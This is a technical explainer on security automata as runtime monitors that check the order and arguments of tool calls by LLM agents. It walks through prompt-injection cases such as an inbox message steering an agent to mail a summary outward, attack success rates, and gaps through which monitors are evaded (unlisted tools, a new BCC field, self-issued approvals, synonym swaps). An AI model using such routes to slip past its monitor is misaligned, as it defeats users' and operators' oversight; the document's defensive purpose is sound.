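# Security automata as runtime policies for AI agents

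## What a security automaton is and what it can enforce

A security automaton is a state machine that reads a running program's actions one at a time and distinguishes the sequences a policy permits from those it forbids. The name comes from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a paper on which policies a system can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before a violation. Schneider had operating systems, mobile code and electronic commerce in mind. Researchers now apply security automata to AI agents, whose actions are requests to outside software.

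An agent here is a large language model working in a loop with tools, which are ordinary functions that read a mailbox, move money or edit a file. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, parses that text, runs any tool call it contains and appends the result to the next request to the model. A tool call consists of a tool name and arguments, for instance `send_email(to, body)`. The calls executed so far, with their arguments and results, form the trace. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) treats each call and each return as a separate event, which is convenient when a rule depends on what a tool returned.

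The monitor is a trusted program between the request and the tool that receives every proposed call and decides whether it may run. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines it by an initial state, a decision function and an update function. The decision function takes the current state, the tool and the arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The update function changes the state after other steps of the agent; for example, it might withdraw a tool once the agent has read text from an untrusted source. The monitor has no access to the model's reasoning, so it decides using the proposed call and whatever it stored about earlier calls.

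### Harmless calls in a harmful order

Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) describes a case that shows why the stored part matters. An email agent has two tools, `fetch_mail` and `send_email`, and its user asks for a summary of her inbox. One message contains instructions for the assistant to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address and not mention it. The agent complies, and the attacker has a copy before the user reads her summary. This is a prompt injection, an attack that works because current models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. Neither tool call looks wrong by itself, because the task required fetching mail and `send_email` exists to send it.

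Suppose the user's company allows mail to outside addresses only after a person has approved it. A rule that checks each call in isolation can't enforce this policy. Such a rule amounts to a list of permitted calls, and the list must include outside mail because that call occurs in the compliant trace `ask_approval`, `send_email`. It must also include `fetch_mail`. The rule therefore permits the trace `fetch_mail`, `send_email`, which contains no approval. Removing outside mail from the list would stop this attack but also block every approved message. A longer or more elaborate list has the same problem, because whether it permits a call can depend only on that call.

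Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, find the same pattern well beyond email. A transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. Their data also give an idea of how badly single-call rules perform in practice. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, against rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval". The recordings contain no approvals, so each rule depended only on the type of call. On the banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of the successful attacks and 79.2% of the benign runs. The benign set is small (roughly thirty runs per group of tasks), but the overlap is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, because legitimate users also ask banking agents to move money.

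### From finite automata to Schneider's version

A deterministic finite automaton is the standard way to give a monitor a small, precise memory. It consists of a finite set of states $Q$, a finite alphabet $\Sigma$ of input symbols, a transition function $\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q$, a start state $q_0$ and a set of accepting states $F \subseteq Q$. The automaton starts in $q_0$, reads a sequence symbol by symbol, moves to the single state given by $\delta$ after each one, and accepts if it ends in $F$. It cannot reread earlier symbols, so the current state has to hold any information about the past that the monitor needs.

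Schneider loosens this definition in several places. His security automaton has a countable set $Q$ of states, which may be infinite, a set $Q_0 \subseteq Q$ of initial states, a countable set $I$ of input symbols and a transition function $\delta : Q \times I \to 2^Q$, which gives a set of possible next states. The automaton keeps track of a set $Q'$ of states it could be in. At the start $Q' = Q_0$, and on each symbol $s$

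$$Q' := \bigcup_{q \in Q'} \delta(q, s).$$

If $Q'$ becomes empty, the automaton rejects the input. There are no accepting states, so a run is acceptable as long as some transition fits, and the automaton can accept both finite and infinite runs. It can have infinitely many states because some rules need ever more memory, such as one that compares a value with the sum of all its earlier values. Schneider doubted that real policies need much storage, and the examples here need only two or three states.

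His first example bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". In "no file read", a `FileRead` step leads to "file read" and every other step leaves the state unchanged. In "file read", every step except `Send` leaves the state unchanged. `Send` has no transition from that state, so if a program tries to send after reading a file, the monitor terminates it before the `Send` happens.

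Many agent systems add an explicit error state instead, and so does Meijer. In his account a runtime monitor follows the tool calls and the automaton changes state with them. As long as the state is compliant the agent carries on, but an attempt to mail an external domain leads to the error state, and this triggers a response such as alerting the user or ending the workflow. Using Schneider's automaton as a pattern, one can write the email rule like this:

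| Current state | `fetch_mail` | `send_email` to own domain | `send_email` to outside domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| no mail read | mail read | no mail read | no mail read |
| mail read | mail read | mail read | error |
| error | error | error | error |

Deleting the bottom row and emptying the cell marked "error" in the middle row gives Schneider's version. To convert back, one adds a new state, directs every missing transition to it and lets every symbol loop there. Both versions forbid the same traces. The treatment of missing transitions still matters when the policy writer forgets a call. Under Schneider's convention, the forgotten call stops the run. If an implementation instead leaves the state unchanged on any call the table omits, the forgotten call goes through.

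The attack from Meijer's inbox takes two steps through this table, from "no mail read" to "mail read" and then to "error". To prevent the leak, the monitor has to look up the second step before `send_email` runs and refuse the call. Meijer objects that even then the agent has already fetched and processed private mail, which is one of his reasons for checking a whole plan before any of it executes.

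### Safety and liveness

A distinction from the theory of concurrent programs determines which rules can be written as security automata. A property, in the technical sense, is a set of traces, so whether a trace belongs to it depends on that trace alone. The definitions also allow infinite traces, to cover agents that run with no fixed end.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every trace outside $P$ has a finite prefix, called a bad prefix, with no continuation in $P$. For example, "no payment before approval" is a safety property. Any trace that violates it contains a first unapproved payment, and the prefix ending with that payment is a bad prefix because a later approval can't undo the violation. This is also why the automaton can't leave its error state.

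A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and it never rules out a finite prefix. An example is "every ticket is eventually answered". However long a support agent has ignored a ticket, it could still answer it, so no finite trace shows that the agent broke the rule. Bowen Alpern and Schneider showed in 1985 that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "pay each invoice once it is approved" combines the safety property that no invoice is paid before approval with the liveness property that every approved invoice is eventually paid.

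### Why stopping a run enforces only safety properties

Schneider considers monitors that observe a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break the policy. They have no model of the program and no information about what it will do later or might have done instead. He shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The monitor observes only one run, so it can enforce only a policy that applies some test $\hat{P}$ to each trace separately. Such a policy is called a property, and a program satisfies it if all of the program's traces pass the test.

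Next, the program might stop at any moment, for reasons of its own. Imagine a trace $\tau$ that fails the test although some longer trace $\tau\sigma$, which is $\tau$ followed by further steps $\sigma$, passes it. The monitor cannot let $\tau$ happen in the hope that the rest will follow, because the run may end right there. It has to prevent $\tau$, and with it every trace that begins with $\tau$. In symbols,

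$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for all } \sigma:\ \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma).$$

Finally, a monitor that rejects a run has to do so at some definite step. If it rejects $\sigma$, it rejects the prefix $\sigma[..i]$ consisting of the first $i$ steps, for some number $i$:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ with } \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i]).$$

Every forbidden trace therefore has a finite prefix that the monitor rejects, and every continuation of a rejected prefix is also forbidden, so the policy is by definition a safety property.

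The ticket rule shows what goes wrong otherwise. When a ticket arrives, the monitor can stop the agent, which leaves the ticket unanswered and so causes the violation, or it can let the agent continue, possibly forever, without answering. Requiring agent runs to be finite doesn't help. Read as "by the end of the run every ticket has an answer", the rule fails on a trace in which a ticket has just arrived and holds on the same trace with an answer appended, which is the combination the argument rules out. In Schneider's commercial example, an automaton can keep a seller from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid, but the seller can still do nothing.

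*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) restates the result for tool-using agents and gives a converse under stated assumptions. It defines enforcement as soundness, meaning that whatever the monitor lets through satisfies the policy, and transparency, meaning that the monitor leaves every compliant trace unchanged. Without transparency, a monitor could avoid violations by blocking everything. The theorem covers deterministic monitors that decide before each call, and policies that at least one trace satisfies. Such a monitor can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the kind of automaton in use can recognise the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite traces that contain no violation yet.

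The theorem assumes that the automaton evaluates every condition correctly. This assumption is reasonable for "the recipient is on the list" but much less reasonable for "the body contains personal data", where Ray himself expects a fallible judge. The theorem also doesn't account for how an agent changes its behaviour after a refusal.

For liveness Ray gives the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". Once the payment has gone out nobody can take it back, and blocking it would spoil the compliant trace in which the confirmation comes next. (A monitor that may hold the payment back and insert it later can enforce this rule, but such monitors do more than allow or stop.)

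### Safety properties that slip through, and a policy that is no property

Schneider notes that some safety properties can't be enforced, even in theory. One example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The rule is a safety property because any violation shows after finitely many steps, but a monitor could prevent the violation only by stopping time. A support desk that promises an answer within ten minutes has the same problem. It can instead limit the agent to, say, twenty tool calls between a ticket and its answer, which the monitor can enforce by halting the agent before the twenty-first call. However, the customer may still wait longer than ten minutes.

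Enforcement also needs complete mediation, which means every relevant action must pass through the monitor, and the transitions must name every such action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The table above covers `send_email`, but if the agent can also invite outside guests to a calendar event and put text in the invitation, mail can leave the company while the automaton remains in a live state (any state other than the error state).

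Non-interference lies outside the whole scheme because it is a hyperproperty, a requirement on several traces at once. It requires that secret inputs leave public outputs unchanged. Suppose an agent reads a confidential mailbox every morning and today posts "nothing to report" in a public channel. An agent that posts this every day regardless of the mail reveals nothing, but one that posts it only on days without a message from a certain law firm lets anyone in the channel learn when the firm writes. Today's trace can be identical for both agents, so no test on a single trace can tell them apart.

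A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider notes that all mechanisms of this class that claim to prevent information flow work this way. "No sending after reading a file" is one such rule, and the email automaton enforces another. It doesn't check whether an outgoing message contains anything from the inbox, so once the agent has fetched mail, it blocks both the attacker's summary and a note to an outside caterer about Thursday's lunch.

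## Writing a rule on tool calls as states and transitions

A policy usually starts as a sentence, such as "once the agent has read mail, it may write to outside addresses only with a person's approval", but a monitor needs a transition table. To write one, a policy author chooses the events the automaton reads, works out what it must store about earlier events, names a state for each stored situation, and fills in the next state for every pair of state and event. The author also decides what happens when the agent calls a tool that the table doesn't list.

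### Choosing the events

Events come from the agent's tools, but they don't have to match the tools one to one. The email rule treats a message to a colleague differently from a message to a stranger, so `send_email` needs two events, `send_internal` and `send_external`. The monitor tells them apart by the recipient's domain, which is a simple case of the guards described in the next section. Fetching the inbox, searching it and opening an attachment all bring mail text into the model's context, so a single event, `read_mail`, can cover all three.

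The event `approve` needs more care because it is the only one that loosens the rule. If the agent could produce it with a tool call, an injected instruction could cause the agent to approve its own message and then send it. The event must therefore represent a person's answer and reach the monitor through a channel that the agent can't write to. The agent's request for approval has no effect on this automaton.

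### Deciding what to store and naming the states

The email rule depends on whether the agent has read mail and whether it has an unused approval that a person gave after the latest reading. An approval makes no difference until the agent has read mail, so the rule needs three live states and an Error state. In Clean, the agent has read no mail. In Sensitive, it has read mail and has no approval. In Approved, it has read mail and may send one outside message.

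The author can test whether the rule has the right number of states. Two histories can share a state if every continuation is either permitted after both or forbidden after both. Sensitive must be separate from Clean and Approved because a single outside message is forbidden only in Sensitive. Clean and Approved must also be separate because two outside messages in a row are permitted from Clean, but only the first is permitted from Approved.

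### Filling in every cell

With four states and four events, the table has sixteen cells:

| Current state | `read_mail` | `approve` | `send_internal` | `send_external` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Sensitive | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Sensitive | Sensitive | Approved | Sensitive | Error |
| Approved | Sensitive | Approved | Approved | Sensitive |
| Error | Error | Error | Error | Error |

Only five cells change the state, but the author has to consider every cell, including some cases that the original sentence didn't settle. Reading mail in Approved cancels the approval, because the person gave it before the agent saw the new mail, which may contain an injected instruction. Sending an outside message in Approved returns the automaton to Sensitive, so one approval covers one message. Two approvals in a row still cover only one message. If the company wanted approvals to add up, the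 automaton would need another state for each additional approval.

In the Clean state, the agent can write to anyone, because it has not yet read the inbox and has nothing from it to leak. A company that wants approval for every outside message can change two cells in the Clean row, so that `approve` leads to Approved and `send_external` leads to Error. Clean and Sensitive then allow the same sequences of later calls, so the policy's author can merge them into one state.

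Here is a permitted trace, in which the agent reads mail, gets approval, writes to an outside address and then writes to a colleague:

$$\text{Clean} \xrightarrow{\text{read\_mail}} \text{Sensitive} \xrightarrow{\text{approve}} \text{Approved} \xrightarrow{\text{send\_external}} \text{Sensitive} \xrightarrow{\text{send\_internal}} \text{Sensitive}$$

If the agent writes to a second outside address instead of the colleague, the trace is forbidden:

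$$\text{Clean} \xrightarrow{\text{read\_mail}} \text{Sensitive} \xrightarrow{\text{approve}} \text{Approved} \xrightarrow{\text{send\_external}} \text{Sensitive} \xrightarrow{\text{send\_external}} \text{Error}$$

The monitor refuses the last call, but it could respond in other ways. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) pairs the transition function with a separate enforcement function, which allows, suppresses or modifies each action. For example, it can insert a confirmation request before a risky operation, so the monitor could prompt the user about an unapproved outside message instead of returning an error.

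Each session needs its own copy of the automaton, so that an approval in one conversation doesn't release a message in another. *Control-Flow Residual Analysis for Symbolic Automata* (2017) makes the same point about ordinary programs, using the rule that a program may not call `write` on a stream before `open`. Opening one stream shouldn't permit writing to another, so each stream gets its own automaton. However, if the agent has a long-term memory that carries mail text between sessions, starting each new session in Clean is wrong.

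The table also doesn't record which message the person approved. Someone might approve a lunch order, and the agent could then send a summary of the inbox. To prevent this, the automaton has to store the approved text or recipient in a register.

### Tools that the table doesn't list

The agent will eventually call a tool that has no column in the table. The conventions for missing transitions then apply to the whole tool. An ignore default lets the call run, and a reject default refuses it. An unlisted call is different from one whose cell leaves the state unchanged, because whoever wrote that cell considered the call and judged it harmless.

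Suppose the IT department installs the calendar tool from the previous section, whose invitations can carry text to outside guests. Under the ignore default, the inbox can leak through the tool without anyone noticing, because the monitor's log looks normal. Under the reject default, the agent can't use the calendar at all, even to look up a free hour, until someone adds events for the new tool and decides what each should do in each live state. Tasks that need the calendar fail in the meantime, but those failures at least get reported because users complain about them.

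Several recent systems reject calls that their rules don't cover. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for agents that use tools, refuses unknown tools and malformed calls. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a policy runtime written in the programming language and proof assistant Lean 4, admits a call only if the policy allows it. By contrast, the rules in *VIGIL* (2026) can flag a violation in an agent's recorded behaviour but can't allow or deny anything, so a step that no rule covers isn't flagged.

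A refusal does less harm if the agent can recover from it. *Soteria* (2026) describes an agent that tried to cancel a flight reservation without first checking whether the passenger had already flown. The monitor blocked the call and returned an error that listed the available actions, and the model corrected itself over the next two steps. But the list doesn't help if the task needs a tool that the policy author forgot to include.

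Another way to reduce this work is to generate a new policy for each task. In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation before the agent reads any untrusted text. The policy is a pattern of permitted tool-call sequences, and the monitor refuses any call that doesn't continue one of them. Since the model sees the current documentation each time, it can include a newly installed tool in the next policy without anyone editing a table. *Sapien* reports that agents under these policies completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted agents. Assuming an attacker fully controls the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. The protection depends on the model translating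 the request correctly, and a vague request produces a broad policy.

A policy can also refer to tools by kind instead of by name. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every tool declare labels for what it can do, how confidential its data are and whether its output is trustworthy. The email rule could then treat every tool labeled "external write" as a source of `send_external`, and the calendar tool would have a column from the day it was installed. This works only if the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but expect an open market for tools to need certification or some other safeguard.

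Neither default helps when a listed tool changes but keeps its name. For example, if an update adds a BCC field to `send_email` and the monitor reads only the main recipient, it still classifies an email to a colleague as `send_internal` when an outside address is in the BCC field.

### Running several policies together

Suppose the company adds a rule about payments and a rule about deleting files, each with three live states. The monitor can run all three automata on the same events and refuse a call if any of them would enter its error state. The combined state is a triple with one state from each automaton, so there are $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ live combinations. Including error states, there are $4^3 = 64$ triples. In the other 37, the trace has broken at least one rule, so a single shared error state can replace them, which leaves 28 states.

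The monitor can keep three current states and consult three tables with four rows each, instead of one table with 28 rows. The difference grows as rules are added. Ten rules of this size have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ live combinations, but their separate tables have only 40 rows in total. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) uses the same construction inside an operating system kernel, with a monitor for each part of a policy. Violating any part permanently violates the whole policy.

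A shared error state doesn't record which rule the agent broke, which is a problem if the rules call for different responses. For example, *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) assigns violations to levels that warn, block, halt or escalate.

The monitor should also look up the next state in every automaton before storing any of them, and store the new states only if none is an error. Otherwise, a refused call can use up an approval. For example, suppose the email automaton is in Approved and the agent proposes an outside message. The automaton permits the message and moves to Sensitive, which uses up the approval. If another rule, which allows five outside messages per session, then refuses the call, the approval is lost even though the message was never sent.

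Reject defaults cause trouble here too. The payment automaton has no column for `read_mail`, so its own reject default would block the agent from reading mail, and the email automaton would block all payments. A better design lets each automaton ignore events outside its subject and uses one separate list of known tools to reject calls to any others. Tiffany and colleagues face the same difficulty because their policies list only what is permitted. They solve it with an operator that interleaves two sub-policies, such as "read the inbox, then send a message" and "search the web, then post". Each call advances one sub-policy and leaves the other unchanged. Each sub-policy has three stages (nothing done, first step done, both done), so the combination has nine.

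### Learning an automaton from recorded runs

Instead of writing tables by hand, someone can record an agent during normal work and build an automaton from what it did. The idea comes from intrusion detection, where researchers in the 1990s profiled the system calls of Unix programs. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies it to agents in a system called Praetor.

In Praetor, a state consists of the latest tool name and up to three before it, so a `send` after `read` and `write` is a different state from a `send` at the start of a session. Whenever one state follows another in a recording, Praetor adds a transition between them. It then deletes states with fewer than three recorded onward steps, along with their transitions, and repeats this until no such state remains. Each transition also gets limits on the arguments, based on the recorded values: a slightly widened range for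 numbers, a fixed set for categories, and a maximum distance in meaning for most text. At runtime, Praetor refuses any call without a matching transition and stays in the same state, so the agent can try something else.

If each state is defined by four tool names, the automaton for a customer service agent with 15 tools can have up to $15^4 = 50{,}625$ states. The finished automaton had 450 states and 620 transitions.

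Dang used 400 benign runs from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, for training and another 100 for testing. The attacks came from Agent Security Bench, with 1,000 attempts for each of five attack types in each of five scenarios. In the three scenarios with structured workflows (customer service, operating system automation and database administration), 2.2% of attacks succeeded against agents protected by Praetor, compared with 79.0% without protection and 12.8% with Aegis, a policy engine that doesn't track the order of calls. Praetor did worse on agents with less predictable work. Attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. The average across all five scenarios was 5.6%.

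A simple list of the tools seen in training would have blocked some of these attacks. In the customer service scenario, 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data failed because their final tool never appeared in the training runs. For operating system automation, which involves 45 tools, the share was only 15%, so the order of calls mattered much more. Praetor may also have blocked some attacks just because they came from unfamiliar tasks, since the benign runs and the attacks come from different benchmarks.

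Another of Dang's experiments partly addresses this by attaching data-theft attacks to the beginnings of benign runs. Of 1,000 such combinations, 14 followed permitted transitions, and the argument limits stopped all 14. Fourteen cases are too few to say much about the limits, since the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate extends to 23%. In a separate test, attackers who replaced words with synonyms got past the text limits 18% of the time. Requiring exact matches for sensitive arguments reduced this to 0.4%, but someone has to keep a complete list of the sensitive arguments.

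The window of tool names limits what Praetor can enforce. Dang tested Praetor on attacks that start with three harmless steps. All of the attacks succeeded when each state included only one preceding tool name, and 45% succeeded with two. With three names, none succeeded in the structured workflows. Longer windows split the recordings into too many rare states, and the share of benign tasks that failed rose to 3.2% with four names and 7.1% with five.

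Even with three names, Praetor can't reliably enforce the email rule. Suppose that in some training runs the agent reads mail and then looks up the calendar four times, and in others it looks up the calendar four times and then writes to an outside address without having read any mail. The state after the fourth lookup is the same in both cases. Praetor would therefore permit the agent to read mail, look up the calendar four times and write to an outside address, unless the argument limits happened to stop the message. The handwritten automaton stays in Sensitive after the agent reads mail, however many lookups follow.

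### Rare is not the same as forbidden

Praetor treats sequences it has seen often enough as permitted and everything else as suspect. This goes wrong in both directions.

First, Praetor can block legitimate work that is rare. Two of the 100 benign test tasks failed because it blocked a call they needed (with so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 7.0%). About two thirds of the blocked calls belonged to unusual sequences. An agent that sends figures to an outside auditor once a quarter could easily be blocked this way. With more recordings (5,000 training runs), the failure rate fell to 0.2%.

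Changes to the tools cause many more failures. When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools without updating the automaton, 24% of benign tasks failed. Updating it with 350 human-approved sequences reduced the failure rate to 3.8%. Dang estimates the work at 8.75 hours, or a minute and a half per sequence, which seems optimistic if the reviewer is supposed to spot an attack.

Second, harmful sequences of tool calls can be common in the recorded runs. If employees ask the agent to forward customer lists to their private addresses during the recording period, the learned automaton will permit it. An attacker could also plant such sequences. Dang assumes that the training runs contain nothing harmful and recommends recording them in an isolated test environment with carefully chosen prompts. But chosen prompts probably cover fewer of the unusual requests that real users make, so the automaton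 is likely to wrongly block more tasks.

Recording more runs doesn't solve the problem of bad habits, because recordings show what the agent did, not which sequences somebody would have forbidden. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, in general, one can't identify a formal language from positive examples alone. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) accept this limit and aim only for a compact summary of observed behaviour. They merge all histories that end in the same activity and drop most transitions that occur only once. On twelve public datasets, this method produced automata with 7 to 43 states.

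These automata permit more than the recordings contain, which lets them follow new runs. The automata rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, but between 61% and 98%, depending on the dataset, of real runs with a single step deleted. This is worrying for enforcing approvals, because the typical violation of the email rule is a permitted trace with `approve` deleted. Cho and colleagues built their automata mainly to predict an agent's next step and whether it will fail, and they deliberately included failed runs. Unsurprisingly, whether a run fitted the automaton was almost useless for judging whether the task succeeded.

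Learned automata seem most useful alongside handwritten ones. If the monitor runs both and refuses any call that either one forbids, the handwritten rule stops the bad habit however often it occurred in training, and the learned automaton may catch an attack that nobody wrote a rule for. A person can also check the handwritten rule's sixteen cells in a few minutes, while few people would read the learned automaton's 620 transitions carefully.

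### Finding rules through hazard analysis

Someone still has to devise the handwritten rules, and one source is the agent's own instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from prompts and checks recorded runs against them. It can extract only rules that someone has already put into words.

Doshi and colleagues instead start from the harm an agent could do. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method used in aviation and other fields. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. A loss is a violation of one of these values. For someone who values privacy, for instance, a leak of private information is a loss. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and writes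 requirements to prevent them. The last step is to turn these requirements into specifications precise enough for software to enforce.

The paper's example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues. There is no attacker, and each call is a normal part of the job. The analysis produces two requirements: notification emails must contain only essential details, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change.

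STPA also has a standard set of questions about each action that help when filling in a table. The analyst asks what happens if the action is missing, occurs when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or goes on too long or stops too soon. For `send_external`, the answers are a reply that never goes out, a message sent without approval, an approval that predates the latest mail, and a series of messages sent on one approval. The table above covers all of these except the missing reply, which is a liveness problem that a monitor can't fix by stopping the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the questions to an AI tool for safety analysis and finds, among other hazards, that the tool might email a report while validation errors are unresolved. This hazard translates directly into a rule about the order of events.

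Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting specifications into four groups: sequences to block, sequences to require, sequences to allow without asking, and sequences that need the user's confirmation. The email rule combines three of these, since it allows internal mail, requires confirmation for outside mail after reading, and blocks outside mail sent without that confirmation. Required sequences are harder to enforce. The second requirement, for example, specifies that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event. A monitor can't make the agent send those emails, though it can refuse all other calls until they have gone out.

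The specifications can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious option for protecting private details, which is to forbid email once the agent has listed the events. But the agent normally has to list the events to find a clash. If it then changes one, the privacy rule forbids the emails that the other rule requires, and the combined automaton is in a live state from which the agent can't comply with both. They also suggest alternatives such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email and using templates approved in advance. Policy authors should therefore check both that bad traces end in Error and that the agent can still finish its work from each live state.

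Doshi and colleagues support this approach with a formal model. An automatic search over traces of limited length found leaks without the policies and none with them. They had not yet built a policy engine for real agents, and the search can't show whether the analysts thought of every important hazard. The calendar example also needs more than a plain transition table, because to check that every attendee gets one email, the monitor has to store the list of attendees, which differs from event to event.

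## Adding conditions on arguments and earlier results

The plain email automaton doesn't record what the user has approved, so an approval for one recipient also allows a message to another. For example, if the user approves a note to a caterer and an injected instruction then makes the agent write to a stranger, the monitor permits that message too.

To repair this, the events need to carry data and the automaton needs somewhere to keep it. Let `approve(r)` and `send_external(r)` include the recipient $r$, and give the automaton a register $x$, a variable that holds the approved recipient. These rows replace the corresponding cells of the earlier table:

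| Current state | Event | Guard | Update | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | `approve(r)` | none | $x := r$ | Approved |
| Approved | `approve(r)` | none | $x := r$ | Approved |
| Approved | `read_mail` | none | empty $x$ | Sensitive |
| Approved | `send_external(r)` | $r = x$ | empty $x$ | Sensitive |
| Approved | `send_external(r)` | $r \neq x$ | none | Error |

The message to the stranger now fails the guard $r = x$, so the monitor refuses it. A second approval overwrites the first, so if the user approves the caterer and then a florist, the agent can write only to the florist. A company that wants both approvals to count needs a register that holds a set of addresses.

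If the agent can write to only three outside addresses, a plain automaton can enforce the same policy with six states: Clean, Sensitive, Error and an Approved state for each address. If several addresses can be approved at once, it needs an Approved state for every non-empty set of addresses, which makes ten states in total for three addresses and over a million for twenty. If the number of addresses is unlimited, no finite number of states is enough.

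*Symbolic Register Automata* (D'Antoni, Ferreira and colleagues, 2018) uses an example from text matching to show how a few registers can greatly reduce the number of states an automaton needs. The pattern checks that every product in a list has the same three-character code and one-character lot number as the first. The automaton with registers has fewer than 50 states, while one without them needs more than 100 billion because its states have to encode every possible code and lot number.

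The register $x$ still doesn't restrict the text of the message, so the agent could send the caterer a summary of the inbox. A second register $y$ for the approved text, with the guard $r = x \wedge b = y$ on the recipient and body, prevents this. The agent then can't correct even a typo after approval, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. If a message can have several outside recipients, the guard has to compare all of them with $x$.

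### The formal definition

A guarded automaton consists of

- a finite set $Q$ of states, with an initial state $q_0$ and a set of error states $Q_{\text{err}} \subseteq Q$,
- a finite set $\Sigma$ of event types, where each event $\sigma(d)$ has a type $\sigma$ and data $d$,
- a finite set of registers with initial values $v_0$, and
- a finite set of transitions, each with a guard $g$ and an update $u$.

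A transition from $p$ to $q$ has the form

$$p \xrightarrow{\ \sigma(d),\ \ g(d,v)\ /\ v := u(d,v)\ } q.$$

The guard is a true-or-false condition on the event's data $d$ and the current register values $v$. If it holds, the automaton moves to $q$ and the update computes the new register values. Transitions from an error state lead only to error states. The monitor stores a configuration $(q, v)$, made up of the current state and register values. There can be infinitely many configurations, but the table that describes them is finite.

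Theorists have studied several versions of this machine. *A Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Register Automata and Symbolic Trace Languages* (2020) uses locations, registers, guards and assignments in much the same way. D'Antoni and colleagues allow any condition on the input from a suitable logical theory, such as "divisible by 3", but compare inputs with registers only for equality. Their machine could check that a payment equals the approved amount, but not directly that it is at most that amount. Such restrictions help with analysing an automaton before it runs. A monitor can evaluate much richer guards because it always works with concrete values.

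Some rules also need counters. Ray considers an agent that may transfer at most a fixed sum $c$ to any one recipient per day. A fixed number of registers can't store the running totals, because the agent may pay any number of people. Ray therefore adds a counter for each pair of recipient $k$ and day $w$, starting at zero, and permits a transfer of $a$ only if

$$\text{spent}_{k,w} + a \leq c.$$

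With a cap of 500, the agent can send 300 to a landlord and 250 to a plumber, but it can't send both sums to the landlord. The day has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplies its own date could start a new allowance at any time.

### Testing guards for overlaps and gaps

Guards make possible two mistakes that can't occur in a completely filled plain table. The guards for a given state and event type can overlap, so that some data satisfy more than one, or leave a gap, so that some data satisfy none. For example, if a payment rule permits payments below 100 and refers payments above 100 to a person, a payment of exactly 100 falls into the gap.

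An SMT solver can find such mistakes. It is a program that takes a logical formula about numbers, strings or other data and searches for values that make it true. It returns such values, called a witness, or reports that none exist. For guards $g_1, \dots, g_n$ on one event type in one state, the author asks the solver about these formulas:

$$\text{overlap: } g_i \wedge g_j \ \text{ for each pair } i < j, \qquad\quad \text{gap: } \neg g_1 \wedge \neg g_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg g_n.$$

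The guards pass if no values satisfy any of the formulas. For five guards, this takes ten overlap queries and one gap query. In the payment rule, the overlap query $a < 100 \wedge a > 100$ has no solution, but the gap query $\neg(a < 100) \wedge \neg(a > 100)$ has the solution $a = 100$. Changing the guards to $a \leq 100$ and $a \geq 100$ closes the gap but creates an overlap at the same value. The pair $a \leq 100$ and $a > 100$ passes both tests, as do the guards $r = x$ and $r \neq x$ in the email rule.

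*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) uses the same overlap query and keeps the witnesses as test inputs. The method assumes that the solver always terminates with a correct answer. A real solver may not return an answer for complicated conditions, particularly those on strings, and the policy's author should then treat the guards as having failed the check.

The solver also needs the right types. The guards "at most 100" and "at least 101" leave no gap if amounts are whole dollars, but if amounts can include cents, a payment of 100.50 satisfies neither. Missing arguments are also easy to overlook. In *VIGIL*, a condition on a missing argument is false, so a ban on amounts above 100 doesn't catch a call with no amount. *LEANGUARD* fails closed, meaning that the runtime refuses the call if the data are missing or malformed.

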